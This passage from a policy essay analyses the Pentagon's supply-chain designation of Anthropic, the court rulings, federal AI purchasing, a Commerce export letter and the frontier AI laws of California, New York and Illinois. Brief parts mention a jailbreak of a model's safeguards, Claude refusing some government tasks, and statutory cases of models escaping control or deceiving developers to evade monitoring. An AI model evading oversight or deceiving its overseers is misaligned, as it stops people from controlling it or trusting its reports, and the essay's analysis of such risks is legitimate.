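Within hours of the ban, OpenAI announced its own deal to supply AI to the Pentagon. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei dismissed the deal's "safety layer" as "safety theater". The deal reduced Anthropic's bargaining power. A developer can refuse to supply its model for a use it considers dangerous, but the buyer may get the same capability from another supplier. Some OpenAI and Google employees, acting in a personal capacity, filed a court brief supporting Anthropic.

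### The argument over a supplier's limits

The government argues first that a commander who builds an operation around a tool has to know it will work. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him at a December meeting that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. During a missile attack, there might be no time for a call. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, told the appeals court in May that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines". On this view, accepting the two existing limits would not solve the Pentagon's problem, since Anthropic might add more once the military depended on Claude.

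Congress and elected officials have the authority to decide what the armed forces may do, while a company's executives answer to neither voters nor the chain of command. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he argued that a vendor creates serious uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful uses of technology the military depends on.

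Anthropic did not dispute that the military makes military decisions, but argued that a developer knows where its own models fail and should be able to state honestly what it will not sell them for. It had disclosed its limits from the start and worked under them for two years. A customer that disliked those limits could buy from someone else, and Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, told the appeals court that this was the less intrusive option Congress required the Pentagon to consider. In Anthropic's view, officials had instead used a label meant for saboteurs to punish it for arguing in public.

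The government has a good reason not to buy a tool it considers unreliable. The same reason applies to a subcontractor that builds Claude into a weapons system, because the Pentagon would then depend on Claude indirectly. It does not apply to a boot supplier whose accounts department uses Claude, or to a civilian agency that uses Claude to summarise documents. Much of the litigation was about measures that went beyond the Pentagon's own need for a dependable supplier.

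### What the two statutes require

Congress wrote the first statute, 10 U.S.C. 3252, out of concern that a global technology industry had left the Pentagon open to attack through its suppliers. It applies only to national security systems, such as those used for intelligence, weapons or military command. The Secretary of Defense can exclude a supplier from these systems because of the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage them, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" them.

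The Secretary must first consult procurement officials and find in writing that exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. He must also notify Congress, and Pentagon rules require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. The exclusion can extend to contractors that provide technology for the protected systems. The statute gives the Secretary no power over other agencies' purchases or over contractors' dealings with the supplier outside that work.

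The second statute, 41 U.S.C. 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Any agency head covered by the Act can use it for the agency's own information technology, and it defines risk more broadly than the first statute does. As quoted in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the definition includes the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" the product's design or operation to deny, disrupt or manipulate its use.

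The agency head must make the same written findings about necessity and less intrusive measures. The supplier normally gets notice and a chance to respond beforehand, but the agency can postpone this for an urgent national security reason. After the determination, the agency can stop buying from the supplier and prohibit contractors from using its products in work for that agency. It cannot tell contractors what to buy for unrelated business.

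A supplier has 60 days to challenge a section 4713 action, and only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, can hear the case. Anthropic therefore filed two suits on March 9. One challenged the section 3252 designation and the two social media orders before Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco. The other challenged the section 4713 designation in the D.C. Circuit. In early rulings, Lin blocked the section 3252 designation and the orders on March 26, but the D.C. Circuit declined on April 8 to suspend the section 4713 designation. The appeals judges weighed what they called "a relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interfering with military purchasing during an active conflict, and had not yet considered whether the designation was lawful, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

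### Judge Lin's ruling for Anthropic

On August 27, Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. The government's entire written rationale was a four-page memorandum by Michael, dated three days after the social media orders. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of an operation. In court, the government produced no evidence that this was possible. Anthropic showed that it could not access, alter or shut down a model the Pentagon had deployed, and that the Pentagon and cloud providers tested each new model before use. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

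Lin concluded that only "trust" set Anthropic apart from its rivals. Michael's memorandum had attributed the loss of trust partly to the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press", which made the case about speech. Anthropic had to show that the First Amendment protected its speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech had substantially motivated the response. The government then had to prove that it would have done the same without the speech.

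The government argued that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused the contract term quietly. Lin rejected this for several reasons. Anthropic's limits had been in place for two years while officials praised Claude, and nobody had mentioned a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public. The ban came a day after Amodei's public refusal. The government had also changed its theory, now saying that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model whatever the contract allowed. Under that theory, accepting the Pentagon's terms on February 27 would not have removed the risk, which makes it harder to believe that the refusal alone caused the punishment.

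She also considered the *Umbehr* rule, under which courts weigh a contractor's speech against the government's interests as a customer. She held that it did not apply because officials had done much more than end a contract. They had permanently barred Anthropic from all federal work and ordered private companies to boycott it. She added that Anthropic would have won even under *Umbehr*, because such broad measures were out of proportion to a hypothetical risk.

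Lin also concluded that officials had violated due process by giving Anthropic no chance to respond before they acted. This mattered because Anthropic could easily have corrected their mistake about how deployed models work. Lin found that a company that openly insists on contract terms was not an "adversary" bent on subversion under the statute, and that Hegseth had no power to order a general boycott. Anthropic lost one major claim, that the President's order exceeded his constitutional powers, and Lin left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

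The officials' statements are the strongest evidence for her finding of retaliation. Hegseth's February 24 ultimatum is evidence against it, because he did not ask Anthropic to stop talking about AI safety and offered to leave the company alone if it accepted one contract term.

### The appeals court's ruling for the Pentagon

The D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one on September 25. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, relied mainly on the ordinary meaning of "manipulate", which he took to be arranging, operating or controlling something. On that reading, Anthropic manipulates how Claude works by training it to refuse some tasks. Anthropic's motives did not matter to the majority, though Katsas wrote that the judges had "no reason to doubt" its "noble intentions".

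Katsas found it reasonable for the Pentagon to worry that a "critical defense system" supported by Claude might "fail to engage", in words quoted by MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. According to the D.C. Circuit, Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped government users from completing tasks, and the dispute over the overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure what to expect.

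The evidence for this was fairly thin. In the refusal incident that the government repeatedly cited in California, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government had also abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment. The judges found it sufficient that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates. The worry about updates is more plausible, because testers cannot try every situation and a new model might refuse an order in one they missed. But any developer's model could fail in this way. Anthropic differed from other developers in having said openly that it would maintain limits.

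The majority also accepted that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available, because reviewing Claude's uses system by system would have been slow and uncertain. Hegseth could therefore choose a "clean break". On the damage to Anthropic's reputation, the judges noted that the company's valuation had reportedly passed $900 billion since the exclusion, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. They held that because the government needed to act quickly, giving Anthropic a chance to respond after the designation satisfied due process.

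On speech, the majority found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for rejecting an essential contract term. Officials had done business with the company through years of its public advocacy and kept negotiating after Amodei published articles calling for limits on military AI.

The majority reconciled the two rulings on the statutes by noting that the word "adversary" in section 3252 suggests hostility, while section 4713 covers "any person". The First Amendment findings are much harder to reconcile. Lin had more evidence of a wish to punish, because she was reviewing two sweeping public orders as well as a designation. But Hegseth made both designations in the same dispute, and the courts disagreed about why he made them.

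### Judge Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson would have read "manipulate" more narrowly, to cover only subversive or deceptive manipulation. In the statute, the word follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", and courts often interpret a general word at the end of a list in light of the specific words before it. At the hearing in May, she had called the designation a "spectacular overreach", according to Law&Crime's *Judge surprisingly unloads on Hegseth's 'spectacular overreach'*.

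Henderson warned that a contractor whose lawful restrictions an official dislikes would now have to accept the official's demands or "risk being designated a national security threat". National Law Review gives more ordinary examples. A software company that can cut off a customer for not paying its bill could "deny" the government access, and one that sends out updates could "manipulate" its product. Officials would still have to find that exclusion was necessary for national security, but the majority gave the Secretary so much discretion on that question that the definition was the main safeguard. Henderson's reading of the definition is more convincing, because Congress had little reason to mention malice if any deliberate control over a product was enough.

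### What remains in force

| Measure | What it required | Position after the rulings |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order of February 27 | All federal agencies must stop using Anthropic's technology | Lin blocked it |
| Hegseth's order of February 27 | Military contractors must have no commercial dealings with Anthropic | Lin blocked it |
| Section 3252 designation | The Pentagon must exclude Anthropic from purchases for national security systems | Lin permanently blocked it |
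| Section 4713 designation | The Pentagon must remove Claude from its systems, and contractors must not use it in Pentagon work | In force |

Civilian agencies can therefore buy Claude, and a military contractor can use it for work unrelated to its military contracts. The surviving designation applies to contractors mainly through a standard clause, FAR 52.204-30, which forbids them to use an excluded product "as part of the performance of the contract".

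A contractor might use payroll software that includes Claude to pay the engineers who work on a Pentagon project. National Law Review considers it uncertain whether the clause covers such back-office systems, and expects some contractors to drop Anthropic's products entirely to be safe. The ban can therefore discourage some of the commercial dealings that Lin said Hegseth had no authority to prohibit.

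On October 13, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider its ruling, before either the same three judges or the full court. Anthropic argues that the panel turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that presumptively covers every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on November 18, saying the case raised no broadly significant legal question. That claim is hard to reconcile with a ruling that lets an agency treat a supplier's ordinary control over its product as a security risk.

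Morse (2026) argues in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Contractors have to comply with the designation until a court or the Pentagon changes it.

### Whose limits the lever can change

The Pentagon used its purchasing power to try to remove two restrictions that Anthropic had placed on its product. A government with other priorities could use the same power to demand safeguards. Hegseth needed only a memorandum to order "any lawful use" terms into military AI contracts, and a successor could use another to require proof that a model is reliable before it helps select targets. The D.C. Circuit's broad reading of section 4713 would make such a demand harder to refuse. If a supplier's ability to alter a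 model counts as a security risk, the Pentagon could insist on testing every update and exclude a developer that refused.

The statute would be less useful against dangers outside the government's systems, because it concerns people who might interfere with a product an agency uses. A model that helps a member of the public make a pathogen may work well for the Pentagon, so officials would struggle to call it a supply-chain risk.

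Procurement is also poorly suited to protecting the public from the government. Both of Anthropic's limits restricted what the government could do, and an administration that wants to keep the option of mass surveillance has little reason to ban it by contract. Under an "all lawful uses" term, the remaining limits are those in public law, so a firm prohibition would have to come from Congress or from a court's interpretation of existing law.

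The designation may also discourage developers from disclosing limits on military use. A developer that announces such limits now risks exclusion, while one that trains similar refusals into a model without publicising them may attract less attention. The military would be worse off with the second developer, because it would discover the limits only when using the model. Congress could reduce this problem by protecting companies that state their terms openly. In July 2026, language in a defence bill would have barred officials from designating a domestic company a supply-chain risk for declining contract terms, according to *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon could still buy from other suppliers under such a rule.

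## How far federal buying power reaches

A government that used its contracts to demand stronger safeguards would have some advantages over a legislature, including speed. GSA took about seven months to bring its AI clause from first draft into force, even with two rewrites, while California took nineteen months from the introduction of SB 1047 to the signing of SB 53.

The buyer also needs no new statute, which is why Kim and Kesari (2026) call contract language a "relatively low friction and politically viable tool" in *How State Governments Should Purchase AI*, a memo for the Federation of American Scientists. They note that New York City has had trouble enforcing an AI disclosure law, and argue for tying disclosure to purchases, where the government has direct leverage over the vendor.

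A buyer can also ask for evidence that would be dangerous to publish. A developer can tell the public that it tested whether a model would help with biological weapons, but it should not publish the prompts that produced the worst answers. The developer can show those prompts to a customer that has signed a confidentiality agreement, and the customer can run its own tests.

San José already vets the AI systems it buys, on a small scale. When a city department wants to buy one, the Digital Privacy Office rates the risk and lets low-risk purchases proceed. For a high-risk system, the office assesses the likely impact and requires the vendor to fill in a fact sheet on the training and test data, the model's performance and how the vendor updates it. Cybersecurity and privacy staff review the answers, then test and monitor the system. Kim and Kesari want states to copy this process and refuse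 to renew a contract without test results. A federal agency could do the same with a frontier model, at least for risks relevant to the purchase.

### What federal contracts are worth to a developer

Federal buying power influences a developer only if the developer wants the sale. Anthropic said in its IPO prospectus that contracts with government agencies made up less than 1% of its annual revenue, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Warns US Government Actions Could Hurt Customer Ties Ahead Of IPO*. Its 2025 revenue was nearly $4.6 billion, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). At that share, government contracts would have brought in less than $46 million.

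Another measure of federal buying power is the size of the Pentagon agreement at the centre of the Anthropic dispute, which was worth up to $200 million over two years, or $100 million a year. The table compares that yearly sum with Anthropic's revenue, and with OpenAI's to show what a contract of the same size would mean to a competitor. OpenAI's 2025 figure comes from *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026), and its 2026 figure from *ChatGPT maker OpenAI’s revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO* (The Business Times, 2026). Anthropic's 2026 figure is four times the $16.8 billion given for July to September in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

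| Developer and period | Revenue at a yearly rate | $100 million as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.6 billion | 2.2% |
| Anthropic, July to September 2026 | $67.2 billion | 0.15% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $13 billion | 0.8% |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | More than $40 billion | Less than 0.25% |

The agreement was meaningful business for Anthropic when it was signed. By the autumn of 2026, the full $200 million equaled a little over one day's sales, which were about $183 million. The exclusion did not visibly slow the company's growth. Anthropic reported $16.3 billion in revenue for the first half of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks from AI* (2026). The President's ban and the Pentagon's designation both came during those six months.

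The figure of less than 1% may slightly understate government demand. Anthropic made 47% of its 2025 sales through Amazon's and Google's cloud platforms, and military users reached Claude partly through other companies' software. Some of that money may have come from federal agencies without appearing as a government contract. Even if the true share were three times as large, losing it would hardly threaten the company.

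The government can hurt a developer more by driving away its other customers than by ending its own purchases. Anthropic warned investors that official hostility could lead it to lose commercial customers, partners and investors, and could cause "significant reputational harm" whatever the final outcome. Companies list even unlikely risks in a prospectus, so the warning is weak evidence by itself. But the designation did give military contractors a reason to avoid Claude, and those contractors may well spend more on AI than the Pentagon.

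### The one-dollar deals

In 2025 the federal government bought frontier AI for almost nothing through OneGov, a programme in which GSA negotiates prices for the whole government. In August OpenAI agreed to supply ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 per agency for a year, which OpenAI's *Providing ChatGPT to the entire U.S. federal workforce* (2025) called "essentially no cost". Six days later Anthropic offered Claude to all three branches of government for $1 (GSA, 2025). Google offered Gemini for $0.47 per agency, and in September xAI offered its Grok models for $0.42, which GSA (2025) described as the lowest price and the longest term so far.

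GSA could hardly have got a lower price, but a developer that receives 42 cents from an agency loses only that much if the agency leaves, so the threat to cancel puts no financial pressure on it. The developers presumably wanted federal staff to get used to their products and agencies to pay more later. FedScoop reported that Google's reseller told agencies they would have to renew at a per-user price when the promotion ended. By May 2026 agencies had placed more than 120 orders and made AI available to about 3.4 million people, according to Birgit Smeltzer, a GSA official quoted in FedScoop's *GSA official on OneGov AI deals*. Smeltzer also said that prices would "eventually increase".

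The government has some leverage even over a company that gives its product away, because the company still wants something from the customer. The government could have asked for safety testing in return for access to millions of users. Its leverage was greatest in the summer of 2025, before agencies had built their work around the products, but GSA's AI clause came more than a year later.

Discounts on usage have since mostly replaced the cheap deals. Developers bill for tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

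- **OpenAI.** The $1 offer ended in September 2026. Its replacement gives 50% off tokens for 27 months from October 1, according to GSA (2026). Agencies pay no platform fee and do not have to commit to any spending, FedScoop's *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028* adds.
- **Anthropic.** The $1 offer ran until October 31. The new deal gives 40% off with no minimum purchase, as Wilkinson (2026), in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*, reported. GSA gave no end date, MeriTalk's *GSA Expands Claude OneGov Deal With 40% Token-Usage Discount* notes.
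- **Google.** The $0.47 offer was due to expire on November 15, according to The Vanguard USA's *GSA and Anthropic set 40% Claude discount under OneGov* (2026).

Paying for use gives agencies a little more weight as customers, because a developer now loses real money when they leave. Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026) estimates that its discount will save the government $1 billion. If that is 40% of the full price, the government would pay $1.5 billion out of $2.5 billion. The estimate also includes state and local buyers and covers an unstated period. Even if these buyers spent the full $1.5 billion in a single year, it would be about 2% of Anthropic's annual sales at the July to September pace. Agencies may also struggle to budget for the new deals. The Vanguard USA cites a warning from the research firm Gartner that vendors are not transparent about how they count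 and bill tokens.

### When the developer refuses and the buyer still needs the product

Anthropic showed in February that a developer can turn down the government's terms and survive. Whether the government can manage without the developer depends on the agency, and the Pentagon did fairly well. *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) reported in mid-June that the Pentagon said it had moved two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's products, less than four months after the ban. It could switch because OpenAI and others were ready to sell to it.

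By contrast, Anthropic says that use of Claude across federal civilian agencies grew about 20-fold in the year to October 2026, even though the President ordered a stop to its use during that period. In October the Department of Health and Human Services announced that it intended to buy Claude models under a sole-source contract, one awarded without competition, according to The Vanguard USA. An agency that has said publicly that only one product meets its needs has little leverage to demand extra safety tests from the product's maker.

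The strongest dependence is probably on Anthropic's Mythos models, which the company restricts because of their skill at finding software vulnerabilities. Defenders want the best tool for finding holes in their own systems, since attackers may soon have something similar. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the government's cybersecurity agency to help federal agencies, state and local authorities, rural hospitals and community banks get access to such tools, including the most capable models where appropriate. TechTarget (2026) names Mythos as an example of the models the order is likely to cover. Later that month the Commerce Department, which had blocked two Anthropic models, let Mythos back first, for a group of trusted cyber-defence partners. Anthropic's growth figures cover Claude as a whole and do not separate out federal use of Mythos. But officials had labelled the company a supply-chain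 risk in March, and by June they were arranging access to its most powerful model.

### What a developer does before it sells anything

Frontier developers use their models internally to write code and carry out research, sometimes for months before release. During that time, a model could help someone inside the company steal secrets, or could act outside its instructions. GSA's clause would not apply because no agency has yet bought the model.

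Anthropic revealed in its prospectus that it had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express. The public learned of the delay because Anthropic wanted to sell shares. Whether to train a model and how well to protect it during training are among the most important safety decisions a developer makes, and a purchasing officer normally has no part in them.

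An agency could try to write a broader contract term, such as one requiring a supplier to test every model before using it internally. A condition so remote from the purchase would raise legal doubts, and the developer could refuse it at the modest cost worked out above.

### What contracts contain and who can read them

Governments often fail to use the buying power they have. Kim and Kesari divided 215 AI contracts from Utah, California and Florida into 3,771 provisions and classified each provision by subject. The averages in the last column are based on a mean of about 17.5 provisions per contract.

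| Type of provision | Share of all provisions | Average per contract |
|---|---|---|
| Standard boilerplate, such as who pays for losses | 77% | 13.5 |
| Transparency, such as audit rights and reporting | 5.3% | 0.9 |
| Cybersecurity, such as encryption and breach notices | 3.0% | 0.5 |
| Fairness and accountability, such as bias testing | 2.4% | 0.4 |

The average contract therefore had less than one provision on transparency, and fewer than half of the contracts can have had one on fairness and accountability. About 12% of the provisions fell outside these four groups.

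These percentages can mislead, because any contract needs a good deal of boilerplate and a single strong audit clause can matter more than a dozen weak ones. Kim and Kesari chose Utah partly because it started many of the agreements that other states later joined, so the three states are not a random sample. They describe the research as ongoing and do not explain in the memo how they checked their classifications. The study also covers only state contracts, many of them for benefits or fraud systems instead of frontier models. Still, it is fairly persuasive evidence of how public buyers behave when nobody makes them ask for more.

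In 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency signed a $47 million contract for a system that included automated fraud detection. Over the next two years the system wrongly accused more than 34,000 people of fraud. Kim and Kesari put its false-positive rate at 93% and found no meaningful provision for bias testing or independent audits in the contract. They found none in the $78 million contract for its replacement either, even though that contract came after the scandal.

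Bad contract wording also spreads from state to state. More than four in five of the state AI contracts in a 2023 collection by the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, went through one cooperative purchasing programme, in which one state negotiates terms that others can adopt. The contracts in that collection ran for an average of seven years. A strong clause in the first contract would spread just as easily, so Kim and Kesari regard contracts as a neglected tool rather than a failed one.

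Even when a buyer obtains good evidence, the public may never see it. An Idaho agency refused to disclose the formula it used to allocate benefits because it considered the formula a vendor's trade secret. Federal disclosures under the 2025 memorandum likewise go to the purchasing agency and need not be published. Confidentiality lets a developer share sensitive test results, but it also prevents outside researchers from checking whether the tests were any good or whether the agency acted on a bad result, and it leaves other customers who use the same model without a warning.

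### A new President can reverse the aims

Speed also has a drawback. According to AGORA's summary in *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, President Biden's 2023 order directed work on mitigating algorithmic discrimination. Less than two years later, President Trump's purchasing order named diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of the dogmas that models must avoid. A developer that had since been building its federal product around the first order's aims would have had to start removing some of that work.

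Policy has also reversed within one administration. In February Trump ordered every agency to drop Anthropic, and in October GSA negotiated a discount with the company for all of them. A court order explains part of that change. Still, a safety programme that takes years to build, such as a team of specialists who test for biological risk, needs more stable support. Congress could provide that by writing the requirement into a statute, but procurement would then lose much of its advantage in speed.

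### Voluntary testing and the June order

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also has voluntary agreements with major developers to test their models before release for national security risks, mainly those involving cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The testing began under President Biden, and Trump's officials kept it. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to such reviews in May 2026, according to techyes' *Trump ai executive order* (2026).

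Under these agreements, CAISI can test even models that no agency intends to buy. The agreements cover some of the dangers that the state laws define as catastrophic. But a developer can decline to sign, and a bad test result does not by itself give CAISI the power to stop a release.

On June 2, 2026 Trump added a second voluntary system in EO 14409, whose text appears in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It works in several steps:

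1. Officials develop classified benchmarks for a model's cyber capabilities and set a threshold.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model crosses it and so becomes a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government may choose together which partners get early access.

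Trump gave officials 60 days to set this up. An earlier draft proposed access 14 to 90 days before release, but Trump put off signing it over worries about competition with China.

The order covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that is ordinary at hacking but dangerous in biology would not qualify. The 30 days also count back from a planned release, so a model kept for internal use has no date to count from, although a developer can ask for an assessment of a model under development.

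Ropes & Gray (2026) describe the order as voluntary in form but consider the institutions it creates significant. TechTarget adds that nobody yet knows how voluntary the review will be for companies that hold federal contracts or are bidding for them. An agency could prefer suppliers that take part. This would tie procurement to the review, and a developer might give early access to all its strongest models to protect its standing as a vendor. This pressure would work best on developers that value federal business, and the revenue figures suggest that contract money alone will not persuade the largest ones.

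Trump's order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence for releasing a model. Wilson Sonsini (2026) pointed out that this disclaimer does not address export controls, and that a model with advanced cyber capabilities is a strong candidate for them.

### The export directive of June 12

On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to impose a licence requirement on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. It did so through an "is-informed letter", which the department uses to tell a particular company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic needed a licence before giving access to any foreign person anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees. Export law treats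 sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States as an export.

Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers that day, presumably because it had no quick way to tell which customers were American. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said that the letter gave no details of the security concern. It understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic had reviewed a demonstration and found that it exposed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak. It argued that no developer can make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, so applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases.

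This account comes from a company with a great deal of money at stake. Outsiders could not easily check it, because the government had not published the directive when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) discussed it. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called this application of export law unprecedented, because the department had restricted the use of a model rather than the transfer of technology.

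The department first allowed Mythos back for selected partners and then withdrew the letter on June 30. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited a new evaluation of the "diversion risks", the risk that the models would end up in the wrong hands, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. He also wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic for two weeks to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic accepted conditions that Lutnick attached to the reversal, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, and restored access on July 1.

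Exclusion from Pentagon purchasing left Anthropic free to sell to nearly everyone else, while a single letter from the Commerce Department cut off every customer of its two best models within hours. The letter led Anthropic to accept conditions in less than three weeks. But it has serious faults as a way to govern frontier AI. It applied to one company, the government did not explain the standard, and rivals could not know what would trigger a similar letter. Anthropic itself said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set by statute.

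### A danger found before release

The export letter concerned models that Anthropic had already released. But a developer might discover a danger while testing a model that nobody outside the company has used. For example, the model might find a weakness in the encryption that banks rely on.

No purchasing term would apply, because the developer would have sold nothing. The 30-day review under EO 14409 depends on a planned release and on the developer's consent. Officials could ask the developer to pause the research, but they would first have to know about it, and none of these federal tools would require the developer to tell them.

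## What the California, New York and Illinois laws require

State law requires some reports about models that a developer has never released. Since January 1, 2026, California has required large frontier developers to send a state office summaries of the catastrophic risks they find when they use their own models internally. New York and Illinois will start requiring the same on January 1, 2027.

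The three laws are very similar. California's SB 53 came first, New York rewrote its RAISE Act in March 2026 to resemble it, and Illinois borrowed from both. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) describes them as "what appears to be an intentionally coordinated set". Most of the duties depend on two definitions, which are worded almost identically in all three laws.

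### What counts as a catastrophic risk

The definition of catastrophic risk is limited to disasters that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, and that involve a model helping with weapons, carrying out attacks or crimes autonomously, or escaping control. The enacted text, the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), covers risk from a company's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model, so a model can pose a catastrophic risk before anyone outside the company has access to it. But all the harm must arise from "a single incident", which excludes harm that builds up gradually. If criminals used a model to commit 1,000 unrelated frauds of $2 million each, the $2 billion total would not count, because each fraud would be a separate incident far below the threshold.

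An autonomous attack or crime counts only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". A hacker who directs a model step by step as it breaks into a power grid is supervising it, so the attack probably falls outside the definition however much damage it does. The attack would count if the hacker gave the model a target and left it to work alone. The definition could also exclude an attack that exploits a flaw a model found in the encryption banks use, if a person oversees every stage.

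Legislators also expressly excluded the federal government's lawful activity, information that people can already get in a substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model, and harm from a combination of programs if the model did not materially contribute to that harm. A fall in share prices does not count as property damage, so a stock market crash would not qualify by itself.

### What counts as a critical safety incident

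A critical safety incident is an event that a developer must report to the state. There are four kinds:

1. someone without authorisation gets into, alters or steals a model's weights, and a person dies or suffers "bodily injury" as a result;
2. a catastrophic risk becomes real and does harm;
3. a developer's "loss of control" over a model kills or injures someone;
4. a model uses "deceptive techniques" on its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

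Deception is the only kind of incident that a company may have to report before anyone has suffered harm. If a foreign intelligence agency stole the weights of a company's best model, the company would have to report the theft only if someone was hurt as a result. A company would probably also not have to report an AI agent that escaped from a test and broke into another company's servers, if the agent injured nobody, did less than $1 billion in damage and did not deceive its developer.

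Legislators presumably wanted to spare state offices from handling many minor reports. But it is strange to require a report of stolen software only if the theft causes bodily injury, because the thief may not use the software for months, and a warning is most useful before then.

The wording on deception covers near misses, with two limits. It excludes behaviour in evaluations designed to elicit deception, which is sensible because developers run those tests to see whether a model will deceive them. The behaviour must also show a material increase in catastrophic risk, and the developer makes that judgement. A company that considers the episode harmless will not report it, and the state office may never know there was a judgement to dispute.

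### California's duties

**Who is covered.** The threshold of 10^26 operations counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. On one reading, a start-up that lightly adjusts someone else's very large open model becomes a frontier developer, though only the lighter duties would apply to it. A company that intends to pass the threshold is covered as soon as it starts training.

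The $500 million revenue test uses the previous calendar year's revenue, so a developer whose revenue first exceeds that amount in 2026 takes on the heavier duties on January 1, 2027. California's Department of Technology must recommend changes to these definitions every year, starting in 2027, but only the legislature can make them. Legislators acknowledged in the Act that smaller companies' models might pose catastrophic risks later.

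A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework for managing catastrophic risk. In it, the company must explain which capabilities it would treat as dangerous, how it tests for them, what safeguards it applies, and how it reviews all this before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company. It must also describe its internal governance and how it uses outside assessors and recognised standards, secures unreleased weights, responds to incidents, updates the framework, and addresses the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

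The company must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

Every frontier developer must publish a **transparency report** by the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The basic contents are easy to supply: a web address, a way to contact the company, the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, how far outside evaluators were involved, and the other steps it took under its framework. It can put all this in the system card it would normally publish.

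Giving a model to an outside organisation mainly for evaluation does not count as release, so testers can have access before the report is ready. Developers may redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. They must keep the unredacted version for five years.

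**Internal use.** A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and tells the office about in writing. They are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law.

The statute requires these assessments only indirectly, by making a company describe in its framework how it assesses internal risks and then follow that framework. A company with a vague framework could therefore have little to send.

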